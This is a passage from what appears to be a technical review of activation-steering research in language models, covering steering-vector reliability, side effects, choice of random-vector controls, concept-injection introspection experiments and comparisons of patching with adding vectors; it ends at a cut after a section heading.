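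Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would respond well. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. In the toy model, *v* has similarities of only 0.46 and 0.03 with the two differences that produced it, so neither pair resembles the average. The other is how well the vector separates the positive and negative examples:

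separation = distance between the two means ÷ typical spread within each set

Braun measured the distance and the spread along the steering direction. Datasets with high agreement and clear separation had larger average effects and fewer reversals.

But high agreement between the pairs' differences does not ensure reliable steering. Braun also built vectors from prompts that included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. The differences then agreed so closely that ten pairs were usually enough to produce a stable vector, yet steering was no more reliable. Across the seven prompt designs, between 29% and 43% of answers moved the wrong way. Repeating similar instructions across the pairs would make their differences agree whether or not the shared part governs the behaviour.

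Adding an average direction can fail to correct an error even when activations contain information about it. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly in at least 60% of attempts but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A classifier distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common class. A separate classifier distinguished the failures from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

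Liu tried 29 combinations of vectors, layers and strengths, and none reliably improved accuracy. The main method changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points on 1,273 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Between 38% and 56% of answers changed in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, so the edits were strong enough to have an effect. The classifier's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on that question (*r* = −0.002).

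Adding a vector that pointed from the average activation of incorrect responses to that of correct ones lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Both averages came from the last token of finished responses, so they may reflect the state of a model that has already reasoned well or badly, rather than anything that causes good reasoning. Before the response began, a classifier could predict this kind of failure with only 54.4% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Liu suggests instead that the direction overlaps with activity the model needs for the task, but the data don't show which explanation is right. A small trained network that adjusted each activation differently raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong, so the negative result applies to fixed vectors and not to every possible edit of these activations.

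### How an added vector travels

An added vector can influence later layers through attention by changing the scores that determine where each head attends, the transformed content the head copies from those positions, or both. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) separated these routes in three models with two to eight billion parameters, using vectors that control whether a model refuses a request.

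For each new token, they ran the model without the vector and recorded all its attention scores. They then ran it with the vector, holding the scores at their recorded values. This uses replacement to find out how an addition works. They blocked the other routes with similar edits. The table gives the average drop in how often steering had its intended effect.

| Route blocked | Fall in success rate (percentage points) |
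|---|---|
| Changes in where heads attend | 8.83 |
| All changes in what heads copy | 64.00 |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to what heads copy | 47.00 |
| The vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45.17 |

Within attention, the added vector acts mainly through the content that heads copy. MLPs also contribute, and in Llama 3.2 3B one of the two refusal tests depended more on them than on what the heads copied. The drops in effect for heads and MLPs overlap, because MLPs also process what the heads have copied.

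A head transforms the added vector with fixed matrices:

direct contribution = scale × W(g ⊙ s)

Here *s* is the steering vector, *g* holds the learned constants of the normalisation step, ⊙ multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate, and *W* combines the matrices with which the head reads and writes content. The prompt affects only the scale, so the direct contribution always points the same way. In Gemma 2 2B, one head turns a refusal vector into a contribution that favours words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". If the same holds for other directions, this would help explain why steering can act like a constant bias towards an answer, whatever the question requires. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, at one layer per model.

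An added direction can also change attention scores, and this change may contribute more to side effects than to the intended effect. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) removes the small part of a steering vector that diverts attention from the tokens the model was attending to. The remaining vector keeps over 95% of the steering effect.

### Different vectors, same behaviour

If only part of a vector affects the output, then many other vectors that share this part will work equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a formal version of the argument. For a small edit,

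change in logits ≈ strength × J × v

where *J* is a matrix that records how sensitive each logit is to each coordinate of the activation. Suppose a vector *n* satisfies J × n = 0. Adding *n* to *v* then makes no difference to the logits, so *v* and *v* + *n* have the same effect, and so does *v* plus any multiple of *n*. In the toy model, (2, 0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5, 50) produce identical outputs, because the third coordinate does nothing. No experiment on outputs alone could show which of the two vectors matches the model's own representation.

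The proof assumes that such an *n* exists, and it applies only near a given activation. *J* can differ between prompts. For instance, the toy output depends on the topic when the variable is 1 but not when it is 0. A vector that looks equivalent on the test prompts may therefore have a different effect on other prompts.

The accompanying experiments are less conclusive than the algebra. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, and the trait scores changed little. But a perturbation of length 1 hardly alters a much longer steering vector, so this result is weak evidence unless the two have comparable lengths. They also compared mean-difference vectors with vectors from another extraction method. The two vectors for sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine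 similarity of −0.54, yet gave similar scores. Both vectors may work, or neither may have much effect. Only a comparison with the unsteered model can distinguish these explanations.

The NormBank study split its directions into a part that the answer letters' logits are sensitive to and a remainder. The sensitive part made up 15.4% of the squared length but reproduced 96.3% of the old-letter effect. The remainder had almost no effect on the letters when scaled up to the full original length. In Braun's experiments, vectors from different prompt designs had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but similar average effects. Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors from three training methods had similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, although the sets of connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90%.

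A vector that makes a model more honest is therefore not necessarily "the honesty direction", and two vectors with low cosine similarity may still work the same way. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that behavioural tests need support from assumptions about the model's internal structure. Researchers can at least compare candidate vectors on new tasks and answer formats, where parts of a vector that seemed irrelevant may begin to affect the model's behaviour.

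### Changes nobody intended

Testing one behaviour gives little information about the rest of the text. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models on 11 behaviours, such as preferring immediate rewards, and compared the responses with unsteered ones. An AI judge scored each response on 15 properties of writing, including formality, ambiguity and use of evidence. The researchers kept only the properties on which the judge agreed reasonably well with a human reader.

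Of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and property, 424 showed a statistically significant shift. Ambiguity rose in 94% of the combinations where it was tested, contradiction in 91% and metaphor in 76%. Other shifts depended on the model. Reasoning became deeper in Qwen3-8B but shallower in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Perplexity, a common quality check that measures how predictable a text is, correlated weakly to moderately with these properties (at most 0.38), so a researcher who relied on it could miss most of the changes.

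Some of these shifts look more like disruption caused by steering than content in the vectors. The comparisons combine steering towards and away from each behaviour. If a vector carried ambiguity, reversing its sign should tend to reduce ambiguity, and the two effects would partly cancel. An increase in the combined results therefore suggests that steering in either direction makes the model's writing less clear. Steering with random directions of the same length would test this directly.

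Adarsh and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by adding a second vector for the affected property. This returned the score to its unsteered level in 78% of cases, and the model kept its steered preference in about 93%. The repair rate is probably too high because the team selected responses whose scores had jumped from one end of the scale to the other, then tried increasing strengths until one worked. Some extreme scores would return to normal after any new edit, and repeated attempts make that more likely. Readers checked 484 of the repaired responses and found 74% free of obvious defects. Repetition was the most common defect.

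### Strength, length and repetition

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation and its length is a fraction *f* of the activation's length, then

new length = old length × √(1 + f²)

angle of rotation = arctan(f)

At *f* = 0.17, roughly the dose in one of Liu's main experiments, the activation rotates by about 10 degrees and grows by 1.4%. At *f* = 1, it rotates by 45 degrees and grows by 41%. At *f* = 3, it rotates by 72 degrees and more than triples in length. Small doses therefore mostly rotate the activation, while large ones also lengthen it, which makes later blocks' contributions smaller relative to it.

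Adding a direction at a fixed strength has less effect on a longer activation, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of the current activation's length. *Angular Steering* (2025) instead rotates the activation, which leaves its length unchanged.

The appropriate steering strength also varies by token. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) notes that ordinary addition applies the same vector to every token at every step of generation. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) points out that rotating every token to the same target angle moves tokens unrelated to the direction the furthest. It therefore sets a lower target for those tokens.

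The effects of adding a vector at every token can build up as a response grows. Later tokens receive the vector directly and also copy its effects from earlier edited tokens. Within any one head, the attention weights sum to 1, so a head that reads ten edited tokens copies a weighted average of their contributions, not ten times the vector. The generated text has no such limit, so shifts can compound from one sentence to the next, as they did in the text-to-speech experiments. Scoring one fixed response with and without the vector removes this feedback from the comparison. Adding the vector at a single position removes the repetition as well.

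A dose-response curve, which plots the effect against the strength, can show the strength at which a vector's effect stops being predictable. Adarsh and colleagues measure steerability by the slope of this curve. On NormBank, predictions from the model's local sensitivities explained 91% of the variation in steering effects at strength 0.2 but 68% at 0.8. One of Liu's vectors raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which is within the range of chance, but lowered it by 3.8 points at a higher strength. A curve is most useful when it includes negative strengths and is plotted alongside performance on unrelated tasks. Even a smooth curve does not identify what the vector encodes, since the NormBank directions changed the scores of answer letters almost in proportion to the strength.

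## What is a fair control for an added direction?

Researchers usually test whether a steering vector works because of what it encodes by comparing it with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector changes the output less, they attribute the difference to what the steering vector encodes. But two vectors of equal length can change a model's output by very different amounts. In the toy model, *v* = (2, 0.5, 0) has a length of 2.06 and raises the first recipient's output by 8.5. The vector (0, 0, 2.06) is just as long but has no effect, because the later layers ignore the third coordinate. Having a larger effect than this control shows only that *v* changes something the model uses.

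Random vectors tend to be weak controls in real models for a similar reason. The usual kind is isotropic, meaning it is equally likely to point in any direction. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, its cosine similarity to any one direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A random vector of length 10 therefore moves the activation by only about 0.16 along that direction and spreads the rest of its length over thousands of others.

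### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested how GPT-2 small responds to small random changes in an activation. They took the activation at the last token of ten-token texts, near the start of the model, and rotated it towards random directions while keeping its length constant. They then measured the KL divergence between the new and original next-token predictions, which is 0 when the two are identical. The divergence barely rose until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and they called this flat region an activation plateau. When they started instead from an activation drawn from a normal distribution, the predictions began to change immediately.

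The proposed explanation relies on superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. Each active feature then causes faint noise in others, which the network must suppress to compute reliably. A random vector adds a little to very many features, so the network would suppress it as noise too. A vector concentrated on a few features would overcome this suppression at a shorter length.

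Heimersheim and Mendel tested this prediction by moving one real activation towards another, which should change relatively few features. The model's predictions did change sooner than they did for random directions. They considered isotropic vectors a poor baseline because these had such weak effects. For most comparisons, they drew random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, so that the random directions were concentrated in the same parts of the space.

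Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found a flaw in that comparison. Moving a fraction *t* of the way from the original activation *x* to a target *y* gives

x + t(y − x) = (1 − t)x + ty

so the edit shrinks the original activation as well as adding something new. Directions that contained −*x* in this way changed the predictions more than directions that did not, whether the target was real or random. Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two other activations, *y*₁ − *y*₂, which leaves *x* in place.

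With this correction, differences between real activations had almost the same average effect at layer 6 as differences between covariance-matched random ones. Isotropic vectors still had a smaller effect. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report saying the flaw might explain much of the apparent sensitivity to real activations. The plateaus did not depend on this comparison.

The correction also shows why replacement and addition need different controls. An unrelated donor is a suitable control for a full patch because the patch and the control both remove the recipient's activation. For an added direction, a control that moves the recipient's activation towards some other activation would be too disruptive.

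An inadequate baseline had made the errors in sparse autoencoder reconstructions seem unusually harmful. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions far more than moving to an isotropic random point at the same distance. Lee and Heimersheim found that most of this excess disappeared against the corrected baselines, although the comparison varied between layers. They also tested sets of individual autoencoder features. All the sets had a larger effect than isotropic vectors, but some had a smaller effect than covariance-matched ones.

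### Are concept directions special?

A stricter test is whether a model responds more to a pure concept direction than to a mixture of two such directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, built mean-difference directions for 33 concepts, including gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. In Gemma-2-9B, they rotated activations at layer 2 towards these directions and measured the resulting change at the second-to-last layer. They defined the edge of the plateau as the angle at which this change passed a set threshold.

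For each pair of directions, they first found the edge along each one separately, then along mixtures of the two. They fitted the results with the equation

(x₁)ᵖ + (x₂)ᵖ = 1

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the distances moved along the two directions at the edge, each divided by the distance needed along that direction alone. (Distance here is the sine of the rotation angle.) If *p* = 2, a mixture reaches the edge after the same total distance as a pure direction. If *p* is larger, the mixture has to go further. For two equally sensitive directions mixed evenly, the extra distance is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) − 1. The last column of the table applies this formula to the average *p*.

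| Type of direction | Average *p* (95% interval) | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference for a concept | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Frequently active autoencoder feature | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| Direction optimised to change later layers | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Average difference of random text pairs | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Direction of greatest variation in activations | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
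| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The fourth row is the closest control for a mean-difference direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim averaged 30 differences between activations, as they would for a concept, but paired the texts at random. Any difference in effect between the concept directions and these must come from the consistent contrast between the paired prompts. Concept directions also gave values of *p* above 2 in five other models. When the researchers gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, *p* fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

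The preference is small, however, and its cause is uncertain. The network might be correcting errors along specific features, or it might be returning any unusual activation to the normal range. Preliminary attempts to find features by searching for directions with a high *p* found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

These exponents also do not measure how strongly a model responds to each direction, because the fit divides that out. The strength of the response varies much more than the exponents do. Measured by the KL divergence of the predictions, the response to some directions was up to 70 times as strong as the response to others. Matching vectors on length does not remove these differences.

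### Choosing what to match

The table compares six controls for a steering vector. All but the last have the same length as the vector under test.

| Control | How to build it | What it also shares with the steering vector | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Draw a vector at random | Nothing | How much it affects later layers |
| Covariance-matched random | Subtract two samples with the covariance of real activations | The directions in which activations vary most | Finer structure of real activations |
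| Difference of two real activations | Subtract the activations of two unrelated texts | Real content | Many contrasts at once instead of one |
| Average of random differences | Average many such differences | The method of construction | A consistent contrast |
| Another task's direction | Build the direction as usual for a different task | A consistent contrast | Which task, and how much it affects the output |
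| Impact-matched random | Adjust a random vector's strength until it disturbs the output equally | The size of the effect | Length, and the kind of effect |

Using another task's direction as the control can expose confounds that random vectors miss. If the two directions come from prompts with the same answer format, both may contain the bias towards an answer letter described in the previous section. Comparing them then removes the shared bias. But the control can also score unfairly low, because it may push the model to perform the other task. A researcher should therefore report the unsteered result too.

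Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, argues for the last option. A random vector that points away from the model's features does less damage than a steering vector of equal length, which makes the steering vector seem more distinctive than it is. Ferrara therefore adjusts the random vector's strength until it changes the next-token predictions as much as the steering vector does, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.

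Impact matching requires a measure of impact other than the outcome being tested. Suppose the outcome is an answer margin, and the researcher strengthens the random vector until it changes that margin as much as the steering vector does. The two vectors will then have equal effects on the margin, whatever they encode. It would be better to match them on the total change in predictions over unrelated texts, then compare their effects on the margin.

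An impact-matched vector can also change the activation too much. If a random vector must be three times as long as the added direction to change the predictions equally, it changes the activation three times as much, and a test sensitive to that internal change would favour the control. A random vector generally cannot match the added direction in both length and impact, so a result that holds up in both comparisons is more convincing than one that holds up in only one.

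### Injecting a concept and asking about it

The choice of control matters a great deal in experiments that test whether language models can report changes to their own activations. Lindsey (2026) introduced this design in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using Anthropic's Claude models. In the prompt, the researcher tells the model that "thoughts" may be injected into its activations and asks whether it detects one. Meanwhile, the researcher adds a vector for a concept such as "dust" or "poetry".

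Lindsey built 50 vectors, one for each word. He recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average activation for other words. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, identified the concept correctly and remained coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, the production models made no false reports in 100 trials.

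Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. The vectors might make the model say "yes" to anything, so he injected them while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". The rate of "yes" answers did not increase. The vectors might also make the model more likely to discuss the concept, and claiming to detect it would be the easiest way to do so. He therefore revised the prompt to let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18% in 50 trials.

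The random-vector control gave a less clear-cut result. Random vectors had no effect until Lindsey scaled them to the length of a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength in the main experiment. Even then, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors with their signs reversed have no obvious meaning, but at strength 4 they worked about as well as the originals. The words the model claimed to notice with these reversed vectors followed no pattern.

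When a model detects an added random vector, the detection is correct, because the researcher did change the activations. It counts against the claim that the model recognised a concept, but not against the claim that it detected a change. The reversed vectors support the claim of detection more than the claim of recognition. They also suggest that where a direction lies relative to real activations may matter more than its meaning, which would make isotropic vectors a poor control for detection as well.

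### A general shift towards "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, repeated the yes-or-no test in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got a very different result from the control questions. They injected ten concept vectors into one sentence of the prompt, at eight layers and five strengths. They measured the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO" instead of sampling an answer. Without an injection, this margin was −3.96, a clear preference for "NO".

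At layer 0 and strength 5, the injection raised the margin by 3.19, and 97.3% of these trials could be classified as detections after subtracting the baseline. But the same injection raised the margin by 3.22 for unrelated questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by an average of 0.01. In this model, the yes-or-no question therefore measured only a shift that affected unrelated questions about equally.

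Averaged over strengths, the shift favoured "yes" at layers 0 and 4 and slightly favoured "no" from layer 8 onwards. Even the rise of 3.19 would leave the average margin at −0.77, so the model would typically still answer "NO". The high accuracy reflects a consistent movement in the logits rather than correct answers.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found much more specific effects in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They injected a concept vector into the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about the injection. The injection could therefore affect the answer only through the stored keys and values from the earlier tokens. With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, it rose from 0.8% to 39.9%.

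Factual questions with obvious answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Some of the apparent contradiction with the Llama result comes from measuring shifts in percentage points. Raising a probability from 0.8% to 39.9% takes a shift of about 4.4 in the yes–no logit margin. If a factual question starts with a 0.001% chance of "yes", the same shift raises it to only 0.08%. A large bias towards "yes" can therefore be almost invisible in probabilities when the model is already sure of the answer. Lindsey's control has the same weakness, because it counts changed answers.

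Answers to less certain questions shifted more. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, answers shifted by up to 25.8 points. With some documents in the prompt, they shifted more than the answer to the injection question. A better control would use unrelated questions with the same initial margin as the injection question and compare the shifts in logits.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced each concept vector with isotropic noise of the same length. Averaged over 16 prompts, noise raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. On one exceptional prompt, noise raised it by 10.9 points and concept vectors by 45.1. These results show that not every vector of that length has the same effect. The model may still be responding to general disturbance, because isotropic noise probably disturbs it much less than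 concept vectors do.

The team's comparison between concepts is more informative here. They injected one of nine concepts and asked the model to pick it from a numbered list, which they reshuffled so that no number always stood for the same concept. The table shows the probability of each choice two layers before the end of the network, with the explanatory document in the prompt.

| Concept | Probability when injected | Average over all nine injections |
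|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Each concept's vector serves as a control for the others, since they all come from the same procedure. The last column shows a strong tendency to choose "programming" and "truth" whatever the vector. The model's choice still depended on which concept the team injected, at least for some concepts. Neither a general bias towards "yes" nor an undifferentiated sense of disturbance could produce that dependence. But the vector could remain in the stored states and influence the choice of number without the model recognising that anyone had inserted it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the reports carry information about the injected concept.

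### Locating the injection

Asking where the injection happened removes the bias towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked which one. Llama answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. It could do both only when the injections were in early layers. The team used the same absolute strengths at every layer, and the norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so the later injections were also weaker relative to the activations.

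These tests used only concept vectors, so they cannot show whether the model located a concept or just the most disturbed sentence. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a random-vector control to a similar task. The models received ten tokens and had to name the altered position or answer "none". Each added vector was three to six times as long as the activation it altered.

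| Model | Concept vectors located | Random vectors located | Any position named, random vector | Any position named, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.84% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 6.71% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

Random vectors did not make the models more likely to report an injection. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what the researcher injects, not just to a large disturbance. Activation plateaus are unlikely to explain this result, because even the shortest of these random vectors would rotate the activation by about 72 degrees. That is well past the 40-degree plateau in GPT-2, though the plateaus in these models may be wider.

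But the comparison gave the concept vectors an advantage. For each model, the team chose the layer and strength at which concept vectors worked best, then screened the model's English vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that it located most accurately. They did no such selection for the random directions. A fairer test would also tune the layer and strength for random directions, screen an equally large pool of them, and evaluate the best ones on new prompts.

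The random vectors also had some effect on the models' answers. When Qwen or Llama named a position after a random injection, it was correct about a quarter of the time (0.84 out of 3.4, and 6.71 out of 24.9). Guessing would be correct a tenth of the time, since the team injected at all ten positions equally often. Some information about the location therefore reached the answer, but usually too little for the model to name a position instead of answering "none".

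Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give stronger evidence that a model can locate random vectors. They added a vector to the activations of one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, a base model without instruction training, and asked which sentence it was, with no option to answer "none". Half the trials used concept vectors and half used isotropic random ones. At layer 0, with vectors four times as long as a typical activation, the model chose the right sentence in 89.6% of trials. It must therefore have located at least 79% of the random vectors, even if it located every concept vector.

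This conflicts with the broader conclusion that models locate only concepts, but not with the results of Zou and colleagues. The two studies used similar layers and relative strengths but different tasks and models. Rubin and colleagues altered every token of a sentence rather than just one, and their forced choice can reveal a weak signal that would be missed if the model could answer "none". Running one model on both tasks, with both kinds of vector, would show which difference matters.

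Locating a disturbance may also require little of the model. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the altered sentence from the activation at the last token. In a network with untrained weights, the classifier reached 37.2% accuracy, compared with 11.1% by chance. Once the network had been trained on 8.4 billion tokens, the classifier reached 98.3%, while the model's answers were still at chance. Attention spreads evidence of the change almost automatically, and the model learns to use that evidence later.

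### Matching the disturbance

None of the random-vector controls in these studies had the same effect on the model's predictions as the concept vectors. Ferrara's study set out to provide a control that did. It tested whether eight open models could detect that someone had altered their computation, using unedited runs and random perturbations as controls.

The matching succeeded in only one model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the random perturbation produced an average divergence of 0.231, compared with 0.234 for the intervention. In Mistral-7B-Instruct the values were 0.080 and 0.057, so the control was about 40% more disruptive than the intervention. The other six models received random vectors of a standard length, with no adjustment for their effect.

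The models also failed at the easier task of telling edited runs from unedited ones. Ferrara measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edited run scores higher than a randomly chosen unedited one, where 0.5 is chance. Over 11,216 pairs from Qwen and Mistral, the AUROC was 0.5007. Because the models showed no detection, the impact-matched control could not show whether disturbance accounts for detection. Ferrara's argument for matching on impact is sound, but his experiment doesn't show that matching would overturn other studies' positive results. His interventions also contained no concept for a model to identify.

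The models failed even though a linear classifier could detect the intervention from their activations, with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. Qwen's stated confidence also separated edited from unedited runs, with an AUROC of 0.647, although its yes-or-no answers did not. After Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen on 400 random directions, it detected all 100 new ones and made no false reports in 100 unedited runs. Models can therefore learn to report arbitrary disturbances, so a null result with random vectors reflects a model's current behaviour rather than a fixed limit.

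These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they control for different things. Unrelated questions test for a bias in the output, and in Llama-3.1-8B that bias explains the whole yes-or-no effect. Norm-matched noise tests whether a vector's length alone is enough to produce the effect, and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B it is not. Neither control shows whether a model notices a concept vector because of its content or because of the size of the disturbance it causes. Researchers could test this by comparing the vectors that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reports most often with random vectors that change its predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. If the model reported both equally often, its "yes" would be a response to disturbance, even though its choice among the nine concepts depends on content.

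## What does it mean when replacing and adding give different answers?

A researcher can test the same behaviour at the same site by replacing an activation or by adding a steering vector. Replacing a recipient's activation *r* with a donor's activation *d* is equivalent to adding *d* − *r*. So if the steering vector works where the replacement fails, or the reverse, the vector must differ from *d* − *r* in direction, length, or both. It is harder to work out what that difference implies about the model.

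### Editing a state that the model goes on to use

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) start with a task in which they know exactly what a successful edit should do. The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, and writes down the state after each move. A state consists of a position, which has four possible values, and a hidden bit. The position depends only on which moves have occurred, but the bit also depends on their order. Making move Q and then T leads to the same position as making T and then Q, but with the opposite bit. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two versions of the rules, based on the mathematical groups Q8 and D8.

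They then edited the activation at the token that states the current bit, at layer 12:

edited activation = original + (mean for the opposite bit − mean for the current bit)

The edit applied only the part of this difference that lies in 16 chosen directions and left the written token unchanged. If the model uses the edited value, it should apply the next move to the opposite bit. It did so in 80% of cases under the Q8 rules and 91% under the D8 rules, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random or perpendicular directions. An edit that scrambled the bit would have produced this result about 50% of the time.

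The edit might still work by pushing the model towards one next bit, whatever the move. The move-swap test checks for this by keeping the edited state and changing the upcoming move, in cases where the two moves lead to different bits. A fixed push would produce the same bit after either move and score 0. The scores were 0.57 and 0.68, so the edit's effect depended on the move.

Another possibility is that an activation from the opposite state also carries the next bit its own run was about to produce. The conflicting-continuation test used activations from real occurrences of the opposite state, chosen so that the donor's next bit was wrong for the recipient's move. The model followed the recipient's move in 80% of Q8 cases and 90% of D8 cases, and followed the donor's continuation in the rest.

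Replacing and adding give the same answer here. Overwriting the whole activation with the average for the opposite state worked no better than the 16-direction edit, and a single real donor activation worked as well as an average. The results also held in Mistral-7B, where the edited state determined the next bit in 93% and 94% of cases.

The team also blocked attention connections to find how the model reads the bit. Under the Q8 rules, blocking one connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. With that connection blocked, unedited runs still gave the right next bit about 80% of the time, so the model can presumably compute the bit another way. Under the D8 rules, blocking any single connection removed at most 24% of the effect, and blocking a set of four removed 69%.

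When the model generated the whole sequence itself, the edit continued to affect later states. In D8, about 86% of these states followed the edited bit at each of the next three steps. They are weaker evidence than the first state, because by then the changed bit is in the text, where the model can read it.

Adding a function vector for the same task also appeared to work, but it changed the activation differently. It produced the intended next bit in 64% of held-out Q8 cases, only modestly more than scrambling would. The vector was about twice as long as the 16-direction edit and had a median cosine similarity of 0.25 with it. At most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in those 16 directions. Later layers might convert the vector into the same internal state, but adding it doesn't produce that state directly.

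### A donor patch that fails where steering succeeds

Shih and colleagues then compared the two interventions on ordinary language tasks. Each donor prompt contains ten worked examples, such as "dog" paired with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", followed by a new word. The recipient prompt contains the same words, including the new one, but pairs the examples with the wrong answers, so the two prompts differ almost only in the pairing.

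The team used separate calibration prompts to choose one setting per model in which a function vector worked well. For Qwen2.5-7B, the task was putting verbs into the past tense, with the edit at layer 7 of 28. For Llama-3.1-8B, the task was translating English into Spanish, with the edit at layer 8 of 32. The team made all edits at the last token of the prompt.

The outcome is the margin between the correct answer and another answer from the same task. To put the two models on one scale, the team divided each gain by the gain from a reference patch, which copies in the donor's last-token activation at the chosen layer and every later layer. The reference patch raised the margin by 4.41 nats in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. The table shows averages over 64 new prompts per model, and a value of 1 equals the reference gain.

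| Vector added to the recipient | Length | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's difference (a one-layer patch) | natural | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector | natural | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector | full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Donor's difference | full strength | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average donor difference | full strength | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's function vector | full strength | 0.665 | −0.028 |
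| Random vector | full strength | 0.175 | −0.316 |

"Natural" means the length of the difference between the donor's and recipient's activations, which was typically 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. "Full strength" means the length at which the function vector worked well in calibration, which was 77 times the natural length in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the activation that the model reaches when it performs the task.

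The first four rows show that the patch and the function vector disagree for different reasons in the two settings. In Qwen, length is enough to explain the disagreement. The donor's difference has almost no effect at its natural length, but it works about as well as the function vector when stretched to 77 times that length. In Llama, stretching the donor's difference does not help, so the direction matters too.

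The near-zero scores at natural length mainly reflect how little the two prompts' activations differ at this site. They aren't evidence that the function vector stops working below some threshold length. In Qwen, a function vector 77 times shorter had about 1/77 of the effect (0.007 × 77 ≈ 0.54), as expected if the effect is proportional to length. Llama's result is too imprecise to rule out the same pattern.

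Qwen's response to the other directions may partly reflect the choice of outcome measure. The alternative answer comes from the same set as the correct one, so for the query "walk" the margin might compare "walked" with "jumped". Any vector that increases the query's influence on the output could raise this margin, even if it has nothing to do with the past tense. Comparing "walked" with "walk" would test for the task itself. The Qwen and Llama settings also differ in task, layer and strength, so the contrast does not establish a general difference between the two models.

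### Why an early patch might fail

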